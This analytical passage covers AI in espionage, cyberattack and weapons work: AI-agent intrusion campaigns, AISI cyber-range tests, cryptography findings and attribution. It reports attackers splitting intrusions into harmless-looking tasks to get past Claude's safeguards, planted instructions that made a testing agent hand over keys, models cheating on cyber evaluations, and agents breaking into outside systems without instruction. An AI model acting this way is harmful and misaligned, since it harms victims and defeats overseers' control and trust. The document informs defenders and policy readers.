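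Cloud companies spread each region's computers over several sites so that one fire or power cut doesn't stop the service. This design protects better against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once, than against an enemy who can attack several sites. In the Emirates, the strikes badly impaired two of the region's three groups of data centres, and many customers lost service. These were commercial facilities, whereas Maven's language model runs on classified networks, so the strikes do not show that Iran interrupted American targeting.

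B can cut the link to a data centre instead of destroying it. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the satellite company Viasat's network, including some that the Ukrainian military relied on. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. Such an attack would cut off a front-line unit from a model running in a distant data centre, even if the model were undamaged.

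Suppliers can do the same by changing a customer's account. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israel had used the company's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Israel could not count on the service even though it is a close American ally and a valuable customer. The Pentagon faced a similar problem when it ended its own arrangement with Anthropic. According to CSIS, Emil Michael said he could not simply turn on other models because connecting each one to classified systems took a lot of work.

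The Pentagon has since added suppliers, and Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that Grok is now used in Maven. A second model helps if one company withdraws or one model turns out to be faulty, but losing a building or cable that both depend on would still disable both. An army can also keep a smaller open-weight model, which no supplier can switch off, on its own computers near the front. It would be less capable, and soldiers would have to practise beforehand, both with it and with no model at all.

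## Espionage carried out with AI agents

Breaking into a foreign ministry's computers involves hours of routine work. Someone has to find out which ones can be reached from the internet, try stolen passwords, explore the network behind them and read the stolen data. Intelligence services have always had more targets worth attacking than people to attack them. AI agents can now do much of this work, and a service can rent them from a company in the country it is spying on or build them from free software.

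### What agents do and what people still do

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account of how attackers divide the work. It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group built software that split each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. The operators posed as security testers, and each task looked harmless by itself.

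People chose which organisations to attack. The agents mapped each organisation's computers, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. They needed a person's approval before breaking in. Once inside, they tried stolen passwords on one system after another, copied databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence. A person made the final decision about what to take. The agents kept written records of each intrusion, which allowed another team to take it over.

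Anthropic gives times for two of these sequences. In the first, from the initial scan to a foothold in the network, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In the second, a database theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and secrets that turned out to be public.

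A Russian-linked group, GTG-20006, also used AI agents to keep its malicious programs from being detected. Spies have to replace such programs once security products can recognise them. Anthropic found that the group's agents watched for this and rewrote each detected program until the security product no longer recognised it. The operators stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

### Three campaigns compared

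The third well-documented campaign is an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026.

| | GTG-1002 (linked to China) | GTG-20006 (linked to Russia) | Taiwan intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical makers and government agencies | More than 20 ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence firms, many tied to Ukraine or drones | Government systems, then suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies |
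| Duration | Start not published; Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 | Not published; Anthropic disrupted it between December 2025 and August 2026 | Four days |
| Automation | 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, by Anthropic's estimate | AI at every stage, but no percentage | Up to eight agents choosing their own next steps, in a system that people built and tuned |
| Results | A "handful" of successful intrusions | Email from at least eight organisations, drone software, over 300,000 identity records | 85 accounts and over 2,500 personnel records |
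| Evidence | Anthropic's records, with no named victims or technical traces | Anthropic's records, technical traces, and a Microsoft report on one method | The attackers' own files, and confirmation from Taiwan's government |

GTG-20006 took the material with the most obvious military use. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied the parts, which could help Russia copy it or find ways to blind it. The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest WiFi and used them to reach travellers connected with Ukraine. It read the WhatsApp messages of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Anthropic's attribution fits earlier public reporting that tied the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American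 and British governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The Israeli security company Dream discovered the Taiwan operation through an online archive of nearly 1,400 files, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. The attackers had built their system from two free agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. When defences blocked one approach, the agents searched security research for another. The Taipei Times (2026) counted 12 waves of attacks in the four days.

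Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the intrusion but described it less dramatically. It called the attack a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional hacking with agents (Liu, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*) and said the agencies had "handled" the incident (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). Warnings to other agencies began on 20 July (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*). If the attack took place in early July, as reported elsewhere, the agents had finished well over a week before the first warning.

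The ministry has not said where the attack came from. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* notes that the attackers' internal messages used the simplified characters of mainland China, while the stolen data used Taiwan's traditional ones. This suggests Chinese operators, but it can't show whether they were an intelligence service, a contractor or a criminal gang.

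### Companies reporting on their own products

Much of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in AI. After Anthropic disclosed the 2025 campaign, independent researchers disputed how unusual it was (*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*), and some suspected a marketing exercise (TechRadar, *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*). Anthropic did advertise Claude's abilities by warning that spies were using it to break into governments, but it also admitted that its safeguards had failed and that its model had invented results, neither of which helps sales.

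The estimate of 80 to 90 percent deserves more suspicion than the claim that the campaign happened. Anthropic based it on the speed and number of requests, which outsiders can't inspect, and did not explain how it weighed one kind of work against another. If a model tries a thousand passwords and a person picks the ministry to attack, the model performs almost all the actions, but the choice of ministry may matter more than any of them. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* quotes a security executive who called the later intrusion "near-autonomous" because people had chosen the targets and assembled the system.

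Dream also sells security to governments. It said the cost of a competent attack had "collapsed", but also that a system this good takes careful adjustment and more work than simply running a model. Both statements could be true if the main expense is building the system and each further use costs little.

Of the three cases, the Taiwan intrusion has the best evidence that it happened, because the victim confirmed it. GTG-20006 has the best evidence of who was responsible. Outsiders have to take most of the GTG-1002 account on trust.

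The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. CNAS's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) notes that Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign only because it ran on Anthropic's platform, and that the American government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used AI. Careful spies who avoided such platforms would be missing from the record. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, calls the 2025 campaign "error-prone and noisy" and contrasts it with SilkParasite, a group that spies on governments in Central Asia and seems to use AI quietly, to write better tools. Bitdefender, the security company that described the group, has only medium confidence that it is linked to China.

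### Whether this is old espionage done faster

China's hackers worked on a large scale before they had AI agents. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a contractor group, which the FBI calls QTFY, that operated from May 2018 to June 2026. It worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. QTFY built a scanner called QScan that spread the search for vulnerable computers across many machines. The group's targets included NASA and the United States Senate, and in September 2024 it broke into Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. The Justice Department seized its internet domains in August 2026.

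Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. Attackers could not make that many attempts by hand, so they were already using ordinary software for much of their search for targets. Agents that scan faster therefore add little.

Ordinary software could not deal with whatever the scan turned up. Every network is different, so a person had to work out what a weak computer was connected to, where the valuable files were and what they meant. Agents can now do much of this. If people still have to do 10 to 20 percent of the work, as Anthropic estimated for GTG-1002, and that share holds when measured in hours, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The gain would be smaller if operators had to spend a long time checking false results. It would also shrink as the service ran out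 of worthwhile targets, though sorting stolen files by machine makes minor targets more worthwhile.

Speed also matters when spies have to replace their tools. Suppose a spying program works for 60 days before defenders detect it, and a human team then needs 30 days to write another. The team can operate for 60 days out of every 90, or 67 percent of the time. If AI agents write the replacement in one day, the figure rises to 98 percent. If defenders instead detect each program after only five days, the human team can operate 14 percent of the time, while a group using agents can still operate 83 percent of the time.

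These numbers are invented, and real groups keep spare tools, but the example suggests that replacing tools quickly helps most against good defenders, who could once wear a group down by exposing it. Uren expects SilkParasite to recover quickly after Bitdefender exposed it for this reason. Detection is still useful because victims learn that someone has stolen from them and which computers to clean.

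### Skill as a clue

Investigators used to treat a skilled attack as evidence that a state was behind it, since few others could afford a team that good. Anthropic has concluded that skill is no longer a reliable sign of a state's involvement. Trend Micro tracks a group that broke into six Mexican government bodies in nine days around New Year 2026 with help from an AI agent. A small gang probably could not have done that without AI, though a state could have.

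Anthropic's case of GTG-10007 shows how hard it can be to tell whom hackers are working for. At least two of the group's operators were undergraduates in China's Hunan province. The group targeted about fifty organisations and used 13 AI agents to collect public material about foreign armed forces on a schedule, even while the operators were away. The collection matched Chinese intelligence priorities, and one student was applying for a hacking job at a security company. But the group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. The students could have been working for the state, practising for a career or stealing for themselves.

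Attackers' tools are also becoming less helpful as clues. Analysts often link attacks by finding the same code in them. SilkParasite has seven families of remote-control programs in several programming languages, and Bitdefender suspects that AI used one design to write two of them separately. If AI wrote new code for each attack, analysts would have much less to match.

An attacker's choice of targets is harder to disguise. Few governments besides Russia's would want both the private messages of Ukrainian officials and the designs of drone parts. But if a government blames the wrong attacker, the mistake can do more harm than the spying.

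### Spying with models that nobody monitors

Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 because both used Claude. An intelligence service that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with any company. Lee cites an August Bloomberg report on the Taiwanese security company TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after they handed scouting and malware writing to DeepSeek and other open models. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails".

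DeepSeek may not have caused the doubling in attacks, since the groups might have expanded anyway, and more attacks don't necessarily mean more stolen secrets. Ordinary software could easily do one of the tasks TeamT5 cited, collecting a thousand internet addresses. Still, spies evidently find the open models good enough for part of the job, so companies can't stop them just by closing accounts.

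Spies may become harder to detect when their accounts are closed. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some users had moved to open models when the company's enforcement became too much trouble. A spy who switches gets a somewhat weaker model but is no longer observed. In the Taiwan case, Dream recovered the attackers' files but could not determine which model they had used.

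### Conversations and keys worth stealing

AI agents leave records that can expose the people running them. Trend Micro reconstructed the Mexican intrusions from leaked conversations, and the archive Dream found made the same possible for the Taiwan intrusions. Governments that use AI for ordinary work have the same problem. A rival that stole a year of a foreign ministry's conversations with an AI model would learn much more than it could from finished documents about what the diplomats were worried about, which drafts they had rejected and what they did not know.

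To use other systems, an agent also needs credentials, such as passwords or the digital keys that let one program use another. Someone who steals an AI account's key can sell it or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense. Anthropic points out that the activity then appears to come from the owner. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

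Another criminal group, GTG-50020, used planted instructions to make an AI vendor's automated testing system hand over its keys. It then used the same method to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. If an intelligence service used this method on a ministry's AI agent, investigators would at first see only the ministry's own agent opening files.

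### Surveillance of dissidents

Governments also use AI agents to spy on their own citizens. In Mali, a single consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to build a system that drew data from the country's mobile operators and compiled files on people. Iranian operators used Claude to build a browser extension that collected people's identities from social networks. In China, a single intelligence office for religious affairs used an AI assistant in place of many teams of analysts and produced thousands of investigations a month. Other Chinese officials used Claude to grade social media posts by political sensitivity and pick people for "control", which could include coercive questioning.

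According to Axios, Klein thinks AI makes this surveillance cheaper but does not fundamentally change whom governments target. But when each investigation took an analyst hours, a government had to leave most minor critics alone, and a system that needs less of analysts' time could include them. Banning the accounts did not end the Malian project, because the government ran the system on its own computers with other models.

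### AI-found weaknesses and old intercepts

Intelligence services record encrypted messages that they can't yet read. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already doing this so that they can decrypt the messages once they have the means. To communicate privately, two computers usually agree on a secret key using public-key cryptography, which relies on a mathematical problem that is easy to set and extremely hard to solve. Someone who has recorded the exchange and later learns to solve the problem can work out the key and read everything it protected. Switching to better encryption protects only the messages sent afterwards.

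A large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that today's main public-key methods rely on, though nobody is known to have built one. Governments are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. In the week of 30 November 2026, AI made news involving both the old and new methods, and many people confused the two.

Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by one of its models, on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum encryption. The attack would need a quantum computer. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in one kind of lattice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says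 NCSC*). Nobody can use these results to read old intercepts. If someone improves the attack and builds the quantum computer, messages that people are sending now under the new standards will be at risk.

The second discovery concerns cryptographic methods in use today, and its details are secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

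Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some cryptography while testing unreleased models. The post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses. In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Constantin (2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

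Before that statement, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite had listed three possible explanations in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*: an attack that works on ordinary computers, a more efficient attack for quantum computers, or a better way to correct quantum computers' errors. Only the first would let a spy read old intercepts now. Later press reports point to a limited form of it. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 7 December that the flaw affects a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography, a common public-key method, and can be exploited without a quantum computer. This fits the NSA's suggestion that another old method, RSA with long keys, could serve as a stopgap.

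If that report is right, anyone who knows the method and can afford to use it can now read some recorded messages. This favors states that have both the method and a large archive. The American government has known about the weakness for some time, and there is no public indication of whether it has exploited it. A rival could find the weakness independently, as the companies hinted when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". It could also steal the method, which might fit in a short document. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies are restricting access to their cryptographic research. Reuters reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for the staff who do this research.

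Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to finish the move by the end of 2030, and American agencies have until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys. Every message sent by an old method before the switch remains exposed for as long as its contents must stay secret. If an embassy sends such a message in 2029 and it must stay secret for 15 years, any practical attack on its encryption before 2044 could reveal it.

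Even when an intelligence service could decrypt an archive of messages, the archive was of limited use because people had to read it. An AI model can now read it cheaply. If breaking the encryption is expensive, the service would have to choose which messages to decrypt, and could use a model to pick them by sender, date and length.

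## Cyberattack and weapons development with general-purpose AI

An intruder who can copy a ministry's files can usually delete them too. Spies and saboteurs need many of the same skills, so an AI agent that is good at getting into networks is useful to both. Some kinds of damage take extra knowledge. Stuxnet's makers had to know exactly which equipment Natanz used, but WannaCry's makers didn't need such knowledge, because locking a hospital's files disrupts it whatever equipment it uses.

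### Tests on simulated networks

The best public evidence on how well models break into networks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. The model must find a way through, combine many steps and recover when one fails.

The Last Ones is a test range that imitates a small company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck among the ordinary office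 computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the industrial part.

By May a newer version of the same model had finished both ranges, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In November AISI tested three OpenAI models on a much harder range called Zero Energy.

| Range | Conditions | Model | Successful attempts | Median time and cost of a success |
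|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak network, planted route, no defenders | Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| | | Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial equipment, no defenders | Mythos Preview (April) | None | – |
| | | Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy | Hardened network, no planted route, automatic protection but no defenders | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
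| | | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| | | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

With ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes on The Last Ones could be luck. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, while its successors succeeded in every run they completed, a difference too large to be luck.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody had planted a way in for the models to find. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's NCSC helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models received a single goal, to take control of the Windows computers in a fictional company's research division. They formed theories about how the defences behaved, tested those theories, and built or repaired their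 own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

The range took five months to build, and AISI expected it to last much longer. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 runs. An intelligence service that obtained such a model without its safeguards could afford to try to break into every network on its target list many times.

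OpenAI built these models for more than hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees skill at cyberattack as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. If so, a company that improves its office assistant or coding tool will also tend to make it better at hacking.

### From a test network to a real one

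Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but nobody watching for intruders. The attack typically took 15 hours, during which a real security team might have noticed it and cut the model off. The test therefore did not measure whether the models could stay hidden, keep their access or cause damage while people tried to stop them.

A setup error also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking through the outer machines. They had no passwords, but AISI treats the result as an attack by someone who already has a foothold. AISI had also switched off a built-in Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or legacy software. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this makes a network simpler to search but also leaves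 fewer ways in.

Other conditions worked against the models, which had no internet access and no human partner. AISI calls their results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks a bigger budget or better supporting software could have improved them.

Models sometimes get good scores by cheating, and in July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A shortcut that exists only in a test makes a model look more capable than it is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate test on real software and hardware, gave lower scores but also showed improvement. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group.

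AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone whose request is refused can reword it and try again, although each attempt gives the company another chance to notice. A state that had stolen the weights would avoid the company's filters and monitoring, and could train the model to stop refusing. The test with safeguards off is therefore more relevant for judging what a capable enemy could do.

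Downloadable models may soon offer the same abilities. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap held, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, between March and June 2027. AISI warned that its measurement did not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps.

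The pace of improvement is hard to measure because models keep becoming too capable for the tests. AISI estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by the time an expert would need. In February it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that AISI could no longer estimate their task length accurately, because only six of its test tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12.

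Cooling Tower is the closest of these tests to physical sabotage. A model that succeeds at it can get from office computers to industrial equipment in a simulated plant. A saboteur attacking a real power station would also have to know how that station's machinery reacts and which safety devices would shut it down before the attack did any damage. Some of this may be written in manuals that a model could steal and read in minutes, but the rest may be known only to the station's engineers.

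### The claim about classified American systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing what he had heard from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. According to Warner, Rudd said that the AI model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. Warner was arguing that companies should have to submit their best models for testing before release.

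The Economist quoted the remark, and people on social media spread it as news that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing an exercise in which American testers attacked their own systems. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to take the words literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out that caveat.

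An unnamed American official then gave the Associated Press a milder version. According to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, the official said that Mythos had found weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily exploited them. Finding a weakness is much less than breaking in and reaching sensitive data, since other defences may still stop an attacker who exploits it.

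The official's version fits one outside test. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview excellent at spotting flaws but less effective at exploiting them. But AISI had already seen the model complete attacks on weak networks, so Warner's version is not absurd. Warner had a reason to repeat the result in its strongest form, and the official may also have had a reason to play it down.

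The NSA has not said what it found. Reports differ on who ran the exercise. TechRadar describes it as joint work with Anthropic, while Straight Arrow describes it as the NSA's own use of the model. The public does not know which systems the testers examined, what access they started with, how much of the work people did, whether defenders were trying to stop them, or whether anyone has since repaired the flaws. The starting access matters most because classified networks are separate from the public internet, so a foreign attacker would first have to find a way in, as Stuxnet's makers did with USB sticks. If the testers started inside, the result is better evidence of what a spy working on-site could do than of what an attacker abroad could do.

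The claim reached a large audience the day before the government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using the model. Whatever Mythos did, the exercise also gave the NSA a list of weaknesses to fix before an enemy found them.

### Weapons projects that used Claude

General-purpose models can also help people develop weapons, partly because modern weapons contain so much software. Anthropic lists conventional weapons among the seven kinds of misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cases include a guided rocket in Yemen, a Russian drone swarm, and Chinese software for suppressing air defences, with targets in Taiwan. The Yemeni rocket was tested but failed.

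A failed test is weak evidence about how much a model helped. Experienced rocket engineers fail tests too, and beginners might reach a launch with a model's advice and then fail because of a badly made part. A better measure is how much further or faster the builders got than they would have without the model, which depends on what they already knew. An established design team might save weeks of routine programming, while beginners might gain more but would be less able to notice the model's mistakes.

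A model is also likely to help less with building a rocket than with developing a drone swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another instead of each having its own pilot. Rocket builders need materials, a workshop and a test site, and they lose a rocket with every failure. Programmers can run a swarm's software thousands of times in simulation before any drone flies, and a model that writes code can fix the software after each run. The drones still have to work in wind and under jamming, which simulations reproduce imperfectly.

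Suppressing air defences means destroying, jamming or avoiding the radars and missile batteries that would otherwise shoot down an attacker's aircraft. The quality of planning software for this depends on its information about the enemy's radars. Most of that information is secret, and a commercial model would not have it. China's armed forces collect such information themselves and have a large arms industry to use it. A model would probably speed up work they could already do.

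These projects used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its strongest ones, Fable and Mythos. The company found no misuse of those two apart from one distillation case. The projects are therefore weak evidence of how much the best models could help. Like the espionage cases, they also include only people whom a company caught.

Anyone who develops a weapon with an American company's model lets that company see the work, and Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. A military planner who types in a list of targets may therefore be revealing it to an adversary. This gives weapons developers the same reason as spies to switch to open-weight models.

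### Whether faster discovery favours attackers

The usual argument that AI will make cyberattacks more damaging has four premises:

1. AI lets attackers find flaws in software much faster.
2. AI lets defenders find flaws faster too.
3. Repairing the systems people use takes longer than finding the flaws.
4. Owners of old industrial systems rarely repair them.

If all four are true, attackers will have more flaws to exploit for as long as repairs lag behind, and the number may keep rising in old industrial systems.

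The first two premises have strong support. Johnson describes an experiment on 15 open-source software projects that Anthropic published in August. AI agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities, while a group that shared information found 266. Attackers and defenders could both use such a group, and so far defenders have published most of the results. TechRadar reports that Mozilla fixed more than 400 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April with help from the AI model Mythos. About 50 organisations with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly two months.

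After a flaw is discovered, the software maker can publish a patch within days, but every customer has to install it, and the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. The NCSC said in 2025 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack had already shrunk to days. An organisation that patches once a month is therefore exposed for most of that month. WannaCry's makers exploited such a delay without any AI agents.

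Patching is slow partly because it is risky, as Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's agent can easily tell whether an exploit worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent has no such clear signal of success, and because it works on live systems, blocking the wrong traffic or installing a faulty patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to approve its actions, which slows the defender down.

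Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) uses simple models of invasions and of attacks through software flaws to examine what happens when both sides invest more. In both models, growing investment helps the attacker while investment is low and helps the defender once it is high enough.

A small example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share of them, p, independently. The owner repairs a share, r, of the flaws that defenders find. The number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

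100 × p × (1 − r × p)

| Share each side finds | Owner repairs all that defenders find | Owner repairs half | Owner repairs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 50 percent | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 90 percent | 9 | 49.5 | 90 |

If the owner repairs every flaw the defenders find, better searching by both sides helps the attackers at first but later hurts them, because the defenders eventually find nearly all the same flaws. In this example the number of usable flaws peaks when p equals 1/(2r), so if the owner repairs half or less of what the defenders find (r ≤ 1/2), every improvement in searching by both sides benefits the attackers. A country's position would then depend more on how quickly its hospitals, ministries and power companies install repairs than on how good its AI models are.

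The example is too optimistic about defenders in some ways. An attacker needs only one good flaw, so nine may be enough, although other defences can still stop the attack. Programmers also keep introducing new flaws as they write software, much of it now with AI models that make security mistakes of their own. However, the two sides may not search independently, which would help defenders. If both use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and defenders who get the model first can repair those flaws before attackers find them. This is the argument for giving software makers access to a model like Mythos before the public.

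The evidence from late 2026 is mixed, and much of it comes from one agency. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, but that by early November experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that three weeks later the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements may be true, since the attackers in the later reports used old weaknesses, not newly discovered ones.

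Those attackers mostly combined free hacking programs with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October. The NCSC found that the programs made attackers faster and more thorough but were easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. All of this happened before or within days of the public release of a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra. After the Zero Energy result, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that frontier models change the risk calculation for every organisation.

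The NCSC nevertheless expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage", because they own their systems and can watch and change them, while an attacker has to explore a network that its owner can look up. Britain is acting on this view. A project that used frontier models to search government networks found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical, and the government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. Chismon's warning that AI currently helps attackers more is consistent with the agency's longer view, because he was describing a period in which nobody has yet made defensive agents safe enough to act alone. He could not say how long that period would last.

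For old industrial systems, the period could be very long. Factories, waterworks and power stations run equipment for decades, sometimes after its maker has stopped issuing patches, and stopping a plant to update it costs money. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will use AI on a large scale to exploit known flaws in such old technology, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. These are also the systems an enemy would most want to disrupt in a war.

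Owners who can't repair a system can separate it from other networks, so that an intruder in the office computers has no path to the machinery. This works only if the separation has no gaps. AISI's engineers meant the inner part of Zero Energy to be unreachable at the start, but the models got in through one misconfigured router.

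## Attacks no government ordered, and the problem of blame

In AISI's tests, AI agents attacked purpose-built test networks. In July 2026, agents taking a similar test at OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems. A month earlier, one of OpenAI's research agents had broken into an Australian government portal. Nobody had told the agents to carry out either break-in. A government that finds an intruder like this in its networks has to decide whom to blame, and spies, criminals and badly supervised agents may all be using the same model.

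### Four explanations for one break-in

Suppose technicians in state A's energy ministry discover that an AI agent has copied files and created a hidden account. State A suspects its rival, state B, but four explanations would fit the evidence.

| Explanation | What would support it | What could confuse investigators |
|---|---|---|
| B's intelligence service attacked | Intercepted orders, or other victims whom only B would want to spy on | B may use contractors or criminals' tools |
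| Criminals attacked with the same tools | A ransom demand, or the files for sale | Some criminals also work for governments |
| A third state attacked and planted evidence against B | Clues that contradict one another | The attacker chose clues that A would expect |
| Somebody's agent went beyond its instructions | Records of an unrelated task | The owner could be a company or B's own army |

Hackers were planting evidence against others, a tactic called a false flag, before they had AI. In February 2018 a malicious program disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of it resembled the work of North Korean hackers, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that somebody had forged one of the matching details. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack, in the same indictment that covered NotPetya.

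### How investigators assign blame

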